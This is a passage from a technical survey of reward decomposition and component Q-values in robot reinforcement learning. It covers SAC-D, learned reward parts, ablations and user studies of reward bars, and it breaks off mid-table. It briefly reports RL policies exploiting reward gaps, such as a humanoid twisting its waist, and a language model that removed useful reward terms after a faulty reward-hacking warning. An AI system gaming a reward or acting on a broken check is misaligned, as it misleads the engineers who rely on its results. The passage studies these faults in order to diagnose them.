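To explain a choice, the system compares the chosen pixel with the best pixel on each term's map. In one grasping scene, these pixels were on a blue cube, a purple bowl and a green cube. One bar chart shows the two component values for each, and another shows the differences between them. The bowl has the wrong shape, and the green cube has a less preferred color. The system then uses a template to explain that the robot chose the blue cube over the green one because of its color. Lu and colleagues also gave the numbers to ChatGPT so that a user could ask why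 the robot chose one object over another.

Lu and colleagues measured how often the robot chose an action with the highest possible reward. Over ten grasping runs, the rate was 90.93 per cent with separate maps and 87.64 per cent with one map trained on the summed reward, so splitting the reward did not harm performance. They infer that the explanations are reliable to some extent. But the test would miss many errors in the components, because only their total affects the choice. If every shape value were 0.3 too high and every color value 0.3 too low, the robot would make the same choices, but the charts would be wrong. The researchers also did not test whether people understood the explanations.

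In one of their ChatGPT examples, all three candidates are cubes, so each would earn the same reward for shape, yet their shape values are 0.52, 0.43 and 0.75. The differences may reflect what the robot expects to pick up afterward, or they may be estimation errors. Either way, it would be misleading to say that one of these cubes is preferable because of its shape.

The instructions to ChatGPT also contain an arithmetic mistake. They give the chosen cube's advantage in shape over another blue cube as −0.09, but the listed values make it +0.09. With the wrong sign, the chosen cube appears worse on both terms, so the terms can't explain the choice. Checking that the differences for the separate terms add up to the difference between the totals would catch this mistake.

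### Finding the parts automatically

These methods need a reward that someone has already divided into terms. Sometimes only the total is available, as with the score in a video game. Marthi (2007), in *Automatic Shaping and Decomposition of Reward Functions*, looked for ways to divide such a reward automatically, to speed up learning rather than to explain actions.

A reward can be split into parts in endless ways, most of them useless. For example, two parts that each equal half the reward add up correctly but explain nothing. An algorithm therefore needs a rule for preferring one split over another.

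*Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions* (Grimm and Singh, 2019) looks for parts of a reward that an agent can obtain separately, so that a policy pursuing one part earns little from the others. This suits tasks with several objects to collect. It fits the cup task less well, because the arm cannot make progress without using effort. *Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) also looks for parts that lead to different behavior, but its method can calculate them only for steps its own policy has taken.

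Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD²*, look at the features behind each part instead. They train a neural network to meet three requirements:

- the parts must add up to the observed reward;
- each part should depend on as few features as possible;
- each part should use some information that the others don't.

The last requirement rules out two identical halves, because both would depend on the same features.

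In the simplest test, an agent earned 2 points for reaching a treasure and lost 2 for hitting a moving monster. The network received the positions of the agent, monster and treasure, but only the total reward. It learned to separate the two sources of reward almost perfectly. When the agent reached the treasure and hit the monster in the same step, the total was 0, but the network predicted parts of 1.92 and −1.84. When neither happened, the total was also 0, and both predicted parts were close to 0.

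The split was less clean in Atari games. In Gopher, a farmer earns 0.15 for filling a hole and 0.8 for catching a gopher. When the farmer caught a gopher, the network assigned about 0.6 to the part that mostly tracked gophers and more than 0.2 to the part that tracked the ground. On the games that Lin and colleagues chose, agents trained with the learned parts still improved faster than those trained by two earlier methods.

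Looking for different features would separate some of the cup's terms, because spill depends on the water level, effort on the torques and progress on the cup's position. But a term that penalizes carrying the cup near a stationary laptop would also depend only on the cup's position. There would be no basis for separating that term from progress, even though an engineer would consider them different criteria.

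### Linking each part to what the robot sees

A component Q-value shows how much a term matters to an action, but not which features of the state produced the value. In *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) first tried a common technique that highlights the areas of an image to which a value is most sensitive. In Gopher, the highlighted area for the hole-filling component included the scoreboard. The score changes because the farmer fills a hole, so the highlighting reversed cause and effect.

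For each part of the reward, their method instead learns a mask that keeps some of the image and hides the rest. Each mask should keep everything needed to predict its part of the reward and little else, and overlap as little as possible with the other masks. One version learns the parts from the total reward, much as *RD²* does. Another starts from known terms, and its policy uses the masked images.

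To test the version that learns the parts, the researchers compared the agent's choices with and without the masks. The choices matched 84.6 per cent of the time in Gopher but only 65.8 per cent in Ms. Pac-Man, so in about a third of Ms. Pac-Man decisions the masks hid something that affected the choice. Dropping the requirements for small, distinct masks raised the Ms. Pac-Man figure to 88.2 per cent, but the masks then kept far more of the image and were harder to read.

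According to the paper, the method works less well when rewards depend on one another. In Ms. Pac-Man, eating a special pill makes the ghosts edible, so the reward for a ghost depends partly on an earlier reward. A robot's reward terms are often linked in a similar way. The arm can earn reward for progress only after grasping the cup, and it can spill only once the cup has moved.

### Who names the parts

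The automatic methods return numbered parts, and people have to decide what each one means. The numbering is arbitrary, because swapping two parts leaves the total unchanged. Lin and colleagues describe the first part in the game UpNDown as the reward for jumping on a car, but when discussing the highlighted images they describe it as the part that attends to flags. The two descriptions may come from different training runs. In the Gopher example with masks, the researchers identified the gopher part by hand after training.

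Naming the parts was fairly easy because the researchers knew the rules of each game and so had a short list of possible names. An engineer who splits an unfamiliar robot reward into parts has no such list, and may give a part a familiar name because the name fits the few examples on the screen. The paper on masks suggests that language models could describe the learned parts, but a model could make the same mistake.

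In *TalkToAgent*, a language model divides the reward's code into parts and uses a short description of the system to name them. An engineer can compare each name with the lines it describes and run the code to check that the parts add up to the original reward.

An engineer can test the name given to a learned part by changing one feature at a time. If "spill" is the right name, lowering the water level should change the part's value, but moving the shelf should not. *RD²* allows this test because it can calculate the parts for any state and action, including ones the robot has never encountered. Its estimates may be poor for states unlike its training data, so the engineer should start with small changes to recorded states.

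## Diagnosing training faults term by term

Component Q-values can also help explain why a robot isn't learning. If the cup-carrying arm never leaves the table, the reward may be badly balanced, the arm may lack a sensor reading it needs, or its neural network may predict returns poorly. The total return would be low in all these cases. MacGlashan and colleagues designed SAC-D to help engineers tell such faults apart.

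### One value output per term

SAC-D builds on soft actor-critic (SAC), a standard algorithm for continuous control. SAC trains a critic, a neural network that estimates Q-values, and an actor, which is the policy. Training shifts the actor toward actions with higher estimated Q-values. SAC also adds a bonus for some randomness in the actions, so that the robot keeps exploring.

SAC-D makes three changes:

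- The critic has one output for each reward term, plus one for the randomness bonus.
- Each output learns from its own term's reward, using SAC's usual update.
- The algorithm multiplies the outputs by their weights and adds them up before it improves the actor.

Because the weights enter only at the last step, an engineer can change one without redefining what any output has to predict.

In this simple form, the method did significantly worse than SAC. One reason is the way SAC guards against overestimates. The actor favors actions with high estimated values, including ones that are high only by mistake, so SAC trains two critics and learns from the lower estimate. Taking the lower estimate separately for each term goes too far, as these invented values for one movement of the cup show:

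| Term | Critic A | Critic B | Lower of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 9 | 7 | 7 |
| Spill | −5 | −2 | −5 |
| Effort | −1 | −1.5 | −1.5 |
| Total | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |

SAC would use 3, the lower total. Taking the lower estimate for each term gives a total of 0.5, which neither critic predicted, so the algorithm undervalues a reasonable movement. SAC-D instead finds the critic with the lower total, here critic A, and uses that critic's estimate for every term.

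For humanoids, Seo and colleagues got better results by averaging the two critics' estimates than by taking the lower one. They did not split their Q-values by term, but averaging would avoid this problem, since averaging each term and then summing gives 3.25, the same as averaging the totals.

The outputs also share most of the critic's network, so correcting one term's estimate can make another's worse. To reduce this interference, MacGlashan and colleagues added an existing method, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad). At each training step, CAGrad looks for a change that makes the smallest improvement among the outputs as large as possible. In their experiments, it tended to give less weight to terms with very large errors, which kept those terms from dominating training.

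### Performance on eight tasks

MacGlashan and colleagues compared the algorithms on Lunar Lander and seven simulated walking and running tasks, with ten training runs each. They used settings already published for SAC. SAC-D with CAGrad scored slightly higher than SAC overall, though its results varied more. It did significantly better on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, in which a two-legged robot must cross obstacles such as pits.

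Without CAGrad, SAC-D performed about as well as SAC or slightly worse on most tasks, but much worse on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant's runs rarely end early, so the critic had few examples of early endings, where all future rewards stop at once. Its errors on these examples destabilized training. When the researchers removed early endings from the task, SAC-D's performance came much closer to SAC's.

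CAGrad slows training, however. On Bipedal Walker Hardcore, SAC completed 174 training steps per second, SAC-D 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad only 26. MacGlashan and colleagues used a general-purpose solver for CAGrad's calculation, so a specialized one might be faster.

### Calculating influence

Ideally, the influence of a term would be the difference between the best policy for the full reward and the best policy without that term. Finding it would take a new training run for every term. MacGlashan and colleagues instead calculate how much the next improvement to the policy's action would change:

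I_i(s) = λ ‖∇_a Q(s,a) − ∇_a Q_¬i(s,a)‖

Here a is the policy's current action, ∇_a is the slope of the Q-value as the action changes, and λ is a step size. Q_¬i is the total Q-value without term i. The two totals differ only by w_i Q_i, so the formula simplifies to

I_i(s) = λ ‖w_i ∇_a Q_i(s,a)‖

A term's influence depends on how steeply its expected contribution changes with the action, so a term whose contribution is large but the same for every action has no influence.

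Suppose the arm's only action is its carrying speed, currently 0.20 metres per second. The table gives invented Q-values, already multiplied by their weights.

| Term | At 0.20 m/s | At 0.21 m/s | Slope | Share of influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progress | 6.00 | 6.30 | +30 | 37% |
| Spill | −1.00 | −1.50 | −50 | 61% |
| Effort | −20.00 | −20.02 | −2 | 2% |
| Total | −15.00 | −15.22 | −22 | 100% |

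Effort makes up most of the Q-value because the arm has to hold the cup up at any speed. But removing the effort term would only change the total slope from −22 to −20, so the policy would still shift toward a lower speed. Removing the spill term would change the slope to +28, and the policy would shift toward a higher speed.

The measure is local, so it can mislead. If no water spills at any speed near 0.20, the spill term has no influence there, even if it is the only reason the arm does not move much faster. Shares of influence also do not show the size of the slopes, so an engineer should look at the raw values too.

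In Lunar Lander, the crash penalty's share of influence was large early in training and then fell. The terms for position, angle and velocity kept large shares to the end, although they are meant to guide learning. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that the agent may rely too much on these terms, and that several others with little influence throughout may be unnecessary or need attention.

### Flat predictions for the landing reward

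MacGlashan and colleagues describe three faults they found this way. The first was in a Lunar Lander agent that landed successfully. Near the end of each run, all its component predictions went flat. To check whether this was a problem, they compared each prediction with the discounted reward the agent went on to receive. Flat predictions were accurate for most terms, but the return from the landing term was still rising.

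The simulator gives the landing reward many steps after touchdown. With a discount factor of 0.99, a reward 25 steps away is worth 78 per cent of its full value, so the critic's prediction should rise as the reward approaches. But the agent's observations stay the same during the delay, so the critic cannot infer how many steps remain.

To fix this, the researchers added an observation that measures the time since the craft stopped moving. They trained new value networks with and without it, then tested them on the last 25 steps of 200 successful landings. With the new observation, the typical error fell from 5.61 to 1.05, and the correlation between predicted and actual return rose from 0.521 to 0.996. The test covered only the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the new observation improves landing.

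The cup-carrying arm would have the same problem if its success bonus arrived only after the cup had stood still for a second. An engineer looking at the total Q-value might never notice the flat section, because errors in other terms could hide it.

### Positive predictions for a crash penalty

The crash term in Lunar Lander can only be zero or negative, so any positive prediction of its return reveals an error in the critic. After the agent had learned to land, its predictions for this term moved back and forth across zero. Juozapaitis and colleagues had found similar errors with the Hybrid Reward Architecture.

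A critic learns partly from its own estimates of later states, and these can carry an error backward. MacGlashan and colleagues blocked this by capping the value that the crash output learns from:

target = min(0, r_crash + γ Q_crash(s′,a′))

They also penalized the critic for any positive crash prediction. The predictions then stayed negative, but the agent didn't land any better. The researchers had shrunk the memory of past experience from one million steps to 20,000 to make the fault more visible, so the fault may be milder in ordinary training.

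### A falling penalty that discouraged walking

Early in training on Bipedal Walker Hardcore, the robot often stood still. The predicted and actual returns from the forward-progress term were both close to zero, which confirmed this. The falling penalty had more influence than forward progress at this stage, but this reversed as the robot improved.

A robot that moves at random falls much more often than it walks, so it learns about the penalty for falling long before it learns about the reward for moving forward. MacGlashan and colleagues started the penalty's weight at 0.01 and raised it to 1 during training, much as Knox and colleagues suggest for cars that learn to stay parked. Over the first 200,000 training steps, the robot made significantly more forward progress than one trained with the penalty's weight fixed at 1.

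The printed formula for their weight schedule doesn't match the accompanying text, so it is worth plotting the schedule before reusing it. After the first 100 training steps, the formula sets the weight at step t to tanh(0.0004(t − 100)), which passes 0.99 before step 7,000. According to the text, the weight comes close to 1 after a million steps.

SAC-D eventually produced good policies for Lunar Lander and Bipedal Walker Hardcore without any of these remedies. The three examples therefore show that engineers can use component values to locate a fault, but not that doing so can save them time or make a failing project succeed.

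### Raising penalties on a schedule

Other robot researchers now routinely raise penalty weights during training. Seo and colleagues increase all of theirs as the humanoid stays up longer, which they say makes exploration much simpler. *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) raises the weights steadily from zero and reports that training becomes less sensitive to their exact values. These schedules apply to every penalty, whereas the influence measure helps an engineer find the one causing the problem.

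Lee warns that sudden changes to a reward can make the critic's targets unstable. Separate critic outputs should reduce this problem, because a new weight affects each output's targets only by changing the policy.

*CLOT* (2026), a system for controlling humanoids remotely, raises its penalties only when the robot is completing enough of each motion. Each qualifying update multiplies the penalty scale by 1.000003, so the full rise from 0.05 to 1 takes about a million such updates. This keeps penalties from growing while the robot is still struggling, provided the measure of performance is good.

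*Beyond Reward Hacking* (Bora, 2026) describes a training schedule that measured progress poorly. A simulated humanoid had to lift one leg, and the schedule required a larger motion whenever the average joint error was below 0.25 radians. The average was only 0.06 to 0.07, so the schedule advanced at every check. But the hip of that leg was missing its target by about 1 radian (59 degrees), and the robot kept both feet on the ground. Averaging over ten joints and the whole motion had hidden the failure. Bora recommends using the largest error instead, and being suspicious of any schedule that never stops a robot from advancing.

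### What component values cannot predict

MacGlashan and colleagues studied only rewards that are weighted sums of several terms. Their critic's predictions also apply only to the current policy. Suppose the critic predicts a spill contribution of −1 and an engineer doubles the spill weight. The prediction would immediately become −2, but after retraining, the arm might carry the cup more slowly and spill almost nothing. The critic can't predict this new behavior or how much progress the arm would lose by slowing down.

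The method also works best with algorithms that learn Q-values, which it needs to calculate influence. This is less of a restriction than it was in 2022. For example, Seo and colleagues trained their humanoids with a version of SAC, which learns Q-values.

In *Efficient Real-World Online Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained real arms from camera images using a SAC critic with two outputs, one for completing the task and one for grasping. Their original system learned to reset a pot in simulation, even with noise added to the images, but its success often collapsed on the real robot without constant human help. The original critic's gradients were much larger on real images, so the researchers suspected that it was predicting the total return poorly.

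The success rate rose from 60 to 80 per cent for moving a tennis ball and from 60 to 90 per cent for a banana. The way the arm and gripper policies learn together had also changed, so the separate outputs may account for only part of the improvement.

### Return curves for each term

Many walking robots learn with proximal policy optimization (PPO), which usually estimates the value of each state but not of each possible action, so it can't supply the slopes needed to calculate influence. Engineers can still plot the return from each term during training. The robot-training framework mjlab logs every term by name and divides each term's total by the length of the run, according to its *Rewards* page.

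Khandelwal and Gupta (2026), in *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, used such curves while teaching a simulated four-legged robot to walk on rough ground with PPO. They set the goals, and the language model Claude did most of the work over more than 70 experiments. In early runs, penalties for posture and similar faults nearly cancelled the reward for following commands. Softening these penalties helped the robot explore.

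Reward curves can mislead when weights change between runs. The best policy had a total reward of 153.4 and a velocity error of 0.263. When Claude raised the two weights for following commands from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4, the total rose to 174.1, but the error worsened to 0.282. Dividing each term's logged contribution by its weight removes this effect. For example, the best policy received about 6 points for forward speed, which had a weight of 7, so it earned about 86 per cent of the maximum for that term.

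Changing one weight at a time and retraining can show whether to raise or lower it, but the result depends on the other weights. In one early experiment with strong penalties, including −10 for body height and −10 for tilt, every run ended with the robot's body hitting the ground. The best policy used the same two weights with other changes to the reward, so ruling them out after the first failure would have excluded it.

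The differences between the best settings were also small. Khandelwal and Gupta report reproducing the best result five times, but the repeat they list has exactly the same reward and error as the original. This suggests the runs shared a random seed, in which case they don't show how much results vary by chance.

### Removing a term and training again

An ablation, which retrains the policy without a term, takes longer than calculating the term's influence, but it lets the policy adapt to the missing term, as in the ideal definition of influence.

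*PGTT* (2025), a method for legged robots on uneven ground, tested two reward terms on stairs with 7-centimetre steps. Removing the reward for moving the feet in rhythm lowered the success rate from 83.4 to 75.5 per cent. Removing a penalty for unwanted foot contact lowered it only to 82.6 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Success rates don't capture everything a reward term does. In *Gait in Eight* (2025), a four-legged robot learned to walk on real hardware, and adding penalties to the terms for following commands halved the number of falls during training. Tests of the finished policy alone would not show this benefit, which matters because each fall can damage the robot.

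A term may also make no difference because its contribution is too small. *Acrobotics* (2025), which trained four-legged robots to cross obstacle courses, found that removing a penalty on changes in torque had a negligible effect. The paper suggests that the penalty's weight may be the reason, since it was a million times smaller than the weight on changes in action. But changes in torque and changes in action have different scales, so the engineer would need to compare the two terms' logged contributions before deciding whether to raise the weight or drop the torque term.

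How a robot fails can be more informative than how much its performance drops. In *FlowDPG* (2026), a robot had to open a small case, handle the pods inside, close the case and put it away. Its reward included a term for progress within each stage and a bonus for finishing a stage.

| Removed | Stage coverage by the end of the sequence | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Progress within a stage | 80% | performance declined gradually over the sequence |
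| Bonus for finishing a stage | 76% | little incentive to finish a stage instead of hovering near its end |
| Both | 60% | the robot often skipped the pods and put the case away |

With both terms removed, the reward did not distinguish a closed case at the start from a closed case at the end. The robot did worse than the imitation policy it had started from. These results suggest that each term prevents a different fault, although the terms' effects partly overlap.

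### Measuring conflicts between terms

PPO can also have one value output per term. Munn, Tidd and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution*, use these outputs to calculate how each term would change the policy's parameters. Each change is a gradient, g, and two terms conflict when their gradients point more than 90 degrees apart:

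g_i · g_j < 0

This measures conflict during learning, whereas influence concerns the choice of action in one state. Across 13 simulated tasks, the average number of conflicting pairs ranged from 0.15 for flying a quadcopter to 30.71 for a humanoid that had to walk and use its arms. An engineer could map these conflicts to find the penalties that work against the main task.

Munn and colleagues also changed PPO to reduce the conflicts. When a penalty on something like torque conflicts with a task term, their algorithm removes the part of the penalty's gradient that opposes the task. This raised rewards by an average of 4.6 per cent over the 13 tasks, and by more where there was more conflict. Separate value outputs alone raised rewards by 2.1 per cent, but they reduced performance by 12 per cent on two further tasks with extra objectives.

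This remedy makes the written weights less informative, because a penalty no longer has its full effect when it conflicts with the task. If an engineer classed spill as a secondary penalty, the algorithm would remove the penalty's effect wherever it hindered progress on the task. The arm could then learn to spill more than a reader would expect from the weights.

### Faults that the logs hide

Automatic checks of the logs can also be wrong. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) tested a system that warned a language model of reward hacking whenever the average reward was above 0.5 and the success rate was below 20 per cent. The walking tasks had no definition of success, so the system recorded a success rate of zero and gave the warning every time. The language model responded by removing useful terms. Correcting the check stopped the false warnings but did not reliably improve walking.

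A log of reward terms also can't show a fault that no term measures. Bora removed a penalty on waist rotation from the humanoid's reward, and the robot then walked with its waist twisted to the 45-degree limit at every step. Its total reward was 27.4, higher than the corrected policy's 25.7, and it fell less often. Engineers can catch such faults by recording quantities outside the reward. mjlab's *Metrics* page describes a separate log for this purpose, which could include the angle of every joint.

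Training logs usually include the random actions a robot takes to explore, and these can look like skill. During Bora's leg-lifting experiment, the logged foot height reached 61 to 69 per cent of its target. Without the random actions, the robot didn't lift its foot at all. Those actions had been tipping the foot onto its toe, which raised the foot's centre of mass. Bora therefore recommends measuring the policy without exploration, and counting foot height only when the foot carries almost no weight.

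Even with an accurate curve, an engineer can keep adjusting the wrong thing. Bora tried seven changes to the reward, the starting position and exploration. Each one improved the term it was meant to improve, but the robot still didn't stand on one leg. The robot couldn't hold the target pose because it put the centre of mass 21 centimetres to the side of the supporting foot. Leaning the supporting leg by 20 degrees brought the centre of mass almost over the foot. When the robot followed the corrected motion with no learned adjustments, it kept the other foot off the ground throughout.

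## What people learn from decomposed rewards

MacGlashan and colleagues found faults in Lunar Lander with a tool they had built, on a task they knew well. It is less clear how much other people can learn from component Q-values. Researchers have tested this mainly with non-experts watching simple games.

### Reward bars in a strategy game

*Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2020) gives the fullest account of the experiment first published in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*. The researchers recruited 124 people at Oregon State University, excluding computer science majors and anyone who had taken an AI course. The participants watched an agent control a tank, which had to attack an object in one of four quadrants at each of 14 decisions. The agent gained points for damaging enemies and lost points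 when its own side took damage.

One group saw reward bars, which split the Q-value of each possible attack into six terms, such as damage to enemy forts. A second group saw saliency maps, which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's predictions. A third group saw both and a fourth saw neither. At each decision, participants predicted what the agent would attack before they saw its choice and any explanation. At the end they described the agent's method in their own words. The researchers graded these descriptions mainly on four basic ideas, each worth 25 per cent. One was that the agent tries to maximize its score.

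People who saw both the bars and the saliency maps scored significantly higher than people who saw neither. The published statistics imply a gap of about 23 percentage points. Neither explanation alone produced a significant improvement over no explanation. However, the difference between everyone who saw bars and everyone who didn't was significant (p = 0.012). Saliency maps were about equally common in both groups, so they are unlikely to explain that difference. The evidence that the maps helped was weaker (p = 0.086).

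The bars also revealed a fault in the agent. It had learned with Sarsa, so its component values included the harm it did to friendly units when it acted at random during training. After training, it attacked friendly units only when it had no other option, yet the bars often showed heavy predicted damage to them even for attacks on enemies. Only about one in eight of the people who saw the bars described this exaggeration, eight people in all, and nobody without the bars did. Others may have noticed it without mentioning it in their final description.

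### When more explanation made things worse

Participants also rated their workload on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire. Those who saw reward bars reported significantly higher mental demand than those who saw only saliency maps. At every decision, showing both explanations added more time than the bars alone and the maps alone added combined. The group that saw both also accounted for 63 per cent of timeouts.

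The extra effort didn't reliably help people predict the agent's behavior. At three of the 14 decisions, the group with both explanations was the least accurate and the group with neither was the most accurate. At one of these, a participant with no explanation correctly guessed that the agent would attack the enemy with the lowest health. A participant with both explanations tried to account for the tank's own health, who was friend or enemy, and which enemies were healthiest, and guessed wrong. No group showed signs of improving over the session.

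The agent ignored enemy tanks unless it had nothing else to attack, even when a tank threatened a friendly city. The bars did help some people make sense of this odd habit, because none of the six reward terms covered damage to enemy tanks. At one such decision, 19 people predicted the attack correctly, and 13 of them had seen the bars. But those 13 were only about a fifth of the people who saw the bars, and random guessing would have been right a quarter of the time.

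The test was demanding because participants had to apply what they had learned from earlier bars to a new situation. They had no more than eight minutes for most decisions, and more time or practice might have helped.

### Naming an agent's priorities

Later studies used an easier task. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues trained simulated cars with different rewards for speeding up, changing lanes and keeping to the right-hand lane. For each pair of terms, participants had to say which one the car prioritized, or whether it was indifferent. Participants in a second experiment made the same judgments about agents playing Pacman, with terms such as eating pills and eating ghosts. After screening, 127 participants remained in the driving experiment and 159 in the Pacman one.

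Some participants saw still images with reward bars, and others saw short videos without them. The researchers also varied whether the moments shown were random samples of the agent's behavior or came from HIGHLIGHTS, an algorithm that selects moments when the choice of action matters most.

Reward bars significantly improved accuracy in both experiments. HIGHLIGHTS helped only in Pacman, and adding it to the bars produced no significant overall gain. It may have helped when priorities were close, as with a car that received 8 points for speeding up and 5 for changing lanes. People who saw bars were right about this car 55 per cent of the time with HIGHLIGHTS moments and 44 per cent with random ones. People who saw only videos were right 26 and 18 per cent of the time, respectively, below the 33 per cent expected from guessing among three answers.

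The Pacman result is less impressive than it looks, because the experiment partly tested whether people could read a chart. The researchers worked out the correct answers about what each agent preferred from the agents' Q-values and actions over several games, and the bars displayed Q-values from the same agents. They could not determine these preferences from the weights alone, because a maze contains far more ordinary pills than ghosts.

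Septon and colleagues also used the Hybrid Reward Architecture, so their bars could show the agent's priorities in the correct order but still poorly predict the reward it would collect. Participants were not asked to predict that reward.

### Showing the action not taken

*Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) introduced COViz, which shows what would happen if the agent acted differently, as a bar chart can't. COViz makes the agent take its second-best action and then lets it continue as usual for a few steps. A video shows the resulting path alongside the real one. For the cup-carrying arm, it might show a slow carry next to a fast one that spills.

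The participants again judged which of two terms a simulated car valued more. Each person saw one kind of explanation in the first study and three kinds in the second, one for each of three cars. The table shows the average share of correct answers.

| Explanation | First study, 115 people | Second study, 49 people |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary video summaries | 31% | not tested |
| COViz videos | 42% | 40% |
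| Reward bars | 45% | 48% |
| COViz videos and reward bars | 64% | 63% |

The combination was significantly better than either part alone in both studies. The second study always tested it last, so practice could have contributed to the gain there, but the first study found almost the same gain without this problem.

It is harder to tell why the combination worked. The reward bars shown alone covered only the action the car chose, while the combination also included bars for the alternative. Component Q-values explain a choice only when they appear beside those of an alternative, as with the slow and fast carries of the cup, so the second set of bars may have contributed as much as the video.

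Amitai and colleagues describe the videos alone and the bars alone as better than random. That would be true if participants could also answer that the car was indifferent, as in the earlier driving study. If they had only two possible answers, guessing would be right half the time, and only the videos and bars together would do better than guessing.

People's opinions were a poor guide to what they had learned. In the second study, 26 of the 49 participants ranked the combination last, and 28 ranked the videos alone first. In the first study, the group with ordinary summaries had the lowest accuracy and the highest average satisfaction, though the differences in satisfaction weren't significant. Septon and colleagues also found that reward bars improved accuracy without a matching rise in confidence or satisfaction.

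### Measuring what a person understands

*Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, by Lindsay Sanneman and Julie Shah of MIT, studies explanations of the reward function itself rather than of the return expected from one action.

*Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) proposes four measures of how closely a person's idea of a reward matches a robot's. An experiment suggested that some of them capture whether the person knows the features and weights, and others whether the person knows what behavior those lead to. *An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2023) uses one measure of each kind.

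For the first, the person ranks the features by importance. The score compares every pair in that ranking with the true order of the weights:

feature ranking = number of pairwise orderings in both rankings / number in either ranking

Suppose the true order for the cup is progress, spill, effort, and someone answers progress, effort, spill. Both rankings put progress above each of the other two terms, so they share two orderings. They differ on spill and effort, and each ranking contributes its own ordering of that pair, which makes four distinct orderings in total. The score is therefore 2/4, or 0.5, even though the person ordered two of the three pairs correctly. The measure relies on the sizes of the weights, so it makes sense only if the features have comparable scales.

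For the second measure, the person demonstrates the best behavior they can think of under the reward:

best demonstration = 1 − (R(best) − R(person's)) / (R(best) − R(worst))

Here R is the true return of a whole run. With the cup's original weights and no discounting, suppose the gentle trip is the best possible run, at 85, and dropping the cup halfway is the worst, at −457.5. Someone who demonstrates the brisk trip, which returns 50, scores 1 − 35/542.5, or 0.94, even though that trip spills too much water to count as a delivery. The score is high because the worst return is so low that ordinary mistakes barely reduce the score.

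The two measures are most useful together. The experts who wrote faulty rewards for Booth and colleagues' gridworld knew all four numbers, so they would have scored perfectly on a test of the weights alone.

### More features, more detail and more work

*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022) compared a broad range of explanations for rewards with different numbers of features. As the number of features rose, people had a higher workload and understood the reward less well. Giving people direct information about the reward worked well at every level of complexity, but giving them all or nearly all of it came with a higher workload.

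Abstractions, which group related features, helped people understand the reward better than any other approach except direct information. They were also associated with lower workload when the reward was complex. For BRUCE's 12 walking terms, an engineer might show three groups: following commands, stepping properly and protecting the hardware. The choice of groups matters, because combining the cup's spill and effort terms as "costs" would hide whether the arm was avoiding spills or saving energy.

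Sanneman and colleagues tested this trade-off more precisely on a 5-by-5 grid in which each square had a reward between −1 and 1. They grouped the squares into between one and eight regions and showed each participant the result as a heat map. Some groupings followed the true rewards closely, while others were equally detailed but less relevant, such as plain vertical strips. This let them vary the amount of detail separately from the map's error, or how badly it predicted each square's reward.

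They analyzed answers from 45 people. Maps with larger errors led to worse understanding on both measures. The correlation between map error and feature ranking was −0.83 for a grid with random rewards and −0.97 for one with smoothly changing rewards. For best demonstration, the correlations were −0.68 and −0.63. This relationship is partly built in, since a map that gives two squares the same color can't show which is worth more. More detailed maps took more work on the random grid (a correlation of 0.53), but the correlation on the smooth grid (0.23) was weak enough to be chance.

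In a second experiment, the reward depended on the colors of samples that people had to collect. More accurate explanations still improved people's feature rankings but no longer reliably improved the paths they chose. Sanneman and colleagues suggest that the more complicated visual displays caused this.

### From games to robots

The studies of reward bars used three to six terms, whereas rewards for walking robots often have a dozen or more. The agents in these studies also chose between a few distinct actions, such as moving left or right. It is much harder to picture a robot arm's next set of motor torques, or a useful alternative to them.

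The task is an even bigger limitation. An engineer who wrote a reward already knows which terms were supposed to matter most, but finding out why the robot behaves differently is difficult. The only evidence on this from the bar studies is that eight people noticed the strategy agent's misplaced fear.

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) gave this harder task to 70 non-experts, who had to identify what in an agent's surroundings had caused it to act unexpectedly. But the explanations did not use reward terms, so the experiment did not test component Q-values.

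No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to test whether component Q-values help people understand a real robot or help engineers debug one, though a small study would be easy to miss. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could disconnect the cup-carrying arm's water sensor, give half the engineers the component values and the other half only the total, and measure how many in each group found the fault and how long they took.

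Recent work with real robots examines how the robot learns a reward, rather than what people learn from one. Merker and colleagues, for example, study an arm that asks about uncertain features. *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) tests a similar idea with preference questions, measuring how well the robot learns and how easy people find the questions.

The closest evidence about engineers comes from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025). Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues asked 11 reinforcement learning practitioners to choose between reward functions for the food-and-water gridworld, with and without an agreement score like the one that helped people set the weights for Lunar Lander. If there are no ties, this score is the share of pairs of runs that the reward and a person rank the same way, minus the share they rank the opposite way. For example, 12 agreements and 3 disagreements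 give a score of 0.6.

With the score, the practitioners' success rate at choosing rewards that produced good policies was 41 per cent higher than when they saw only the reward functions. The score also cut their reported workload by a factor of 1.5, and nine of the 11 preferred having it. But it can't replace separate terms when something goes wrong, because it can show that a reward ranks runs badly but not which term to change.

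## Why readable terms can misstate the objective

A person who understands every term of a reward can still be wrong about what its designer wanted or what the robot will do. The weights may be one of many sets that fit the data, a term may not measure what its name suggests, and the robot may learn to pursue something other than the reward.

### Several sets of weights can fit the same data

Suppose an engineer uses demonstrations to fit weights for two penalties on the cup-carrying arm, one for spill and one for jerk, which is how quickly the arm's acceleration changes. In the recorded trips, the jerk value is always twice the spill value. The table shows three sets of weights that fit these trips equally well.

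| Weights (spill, jerk) | Recorded step with values (−1, −2) | Smooth motion that spills, (−5, 0) |
|---|---|---|
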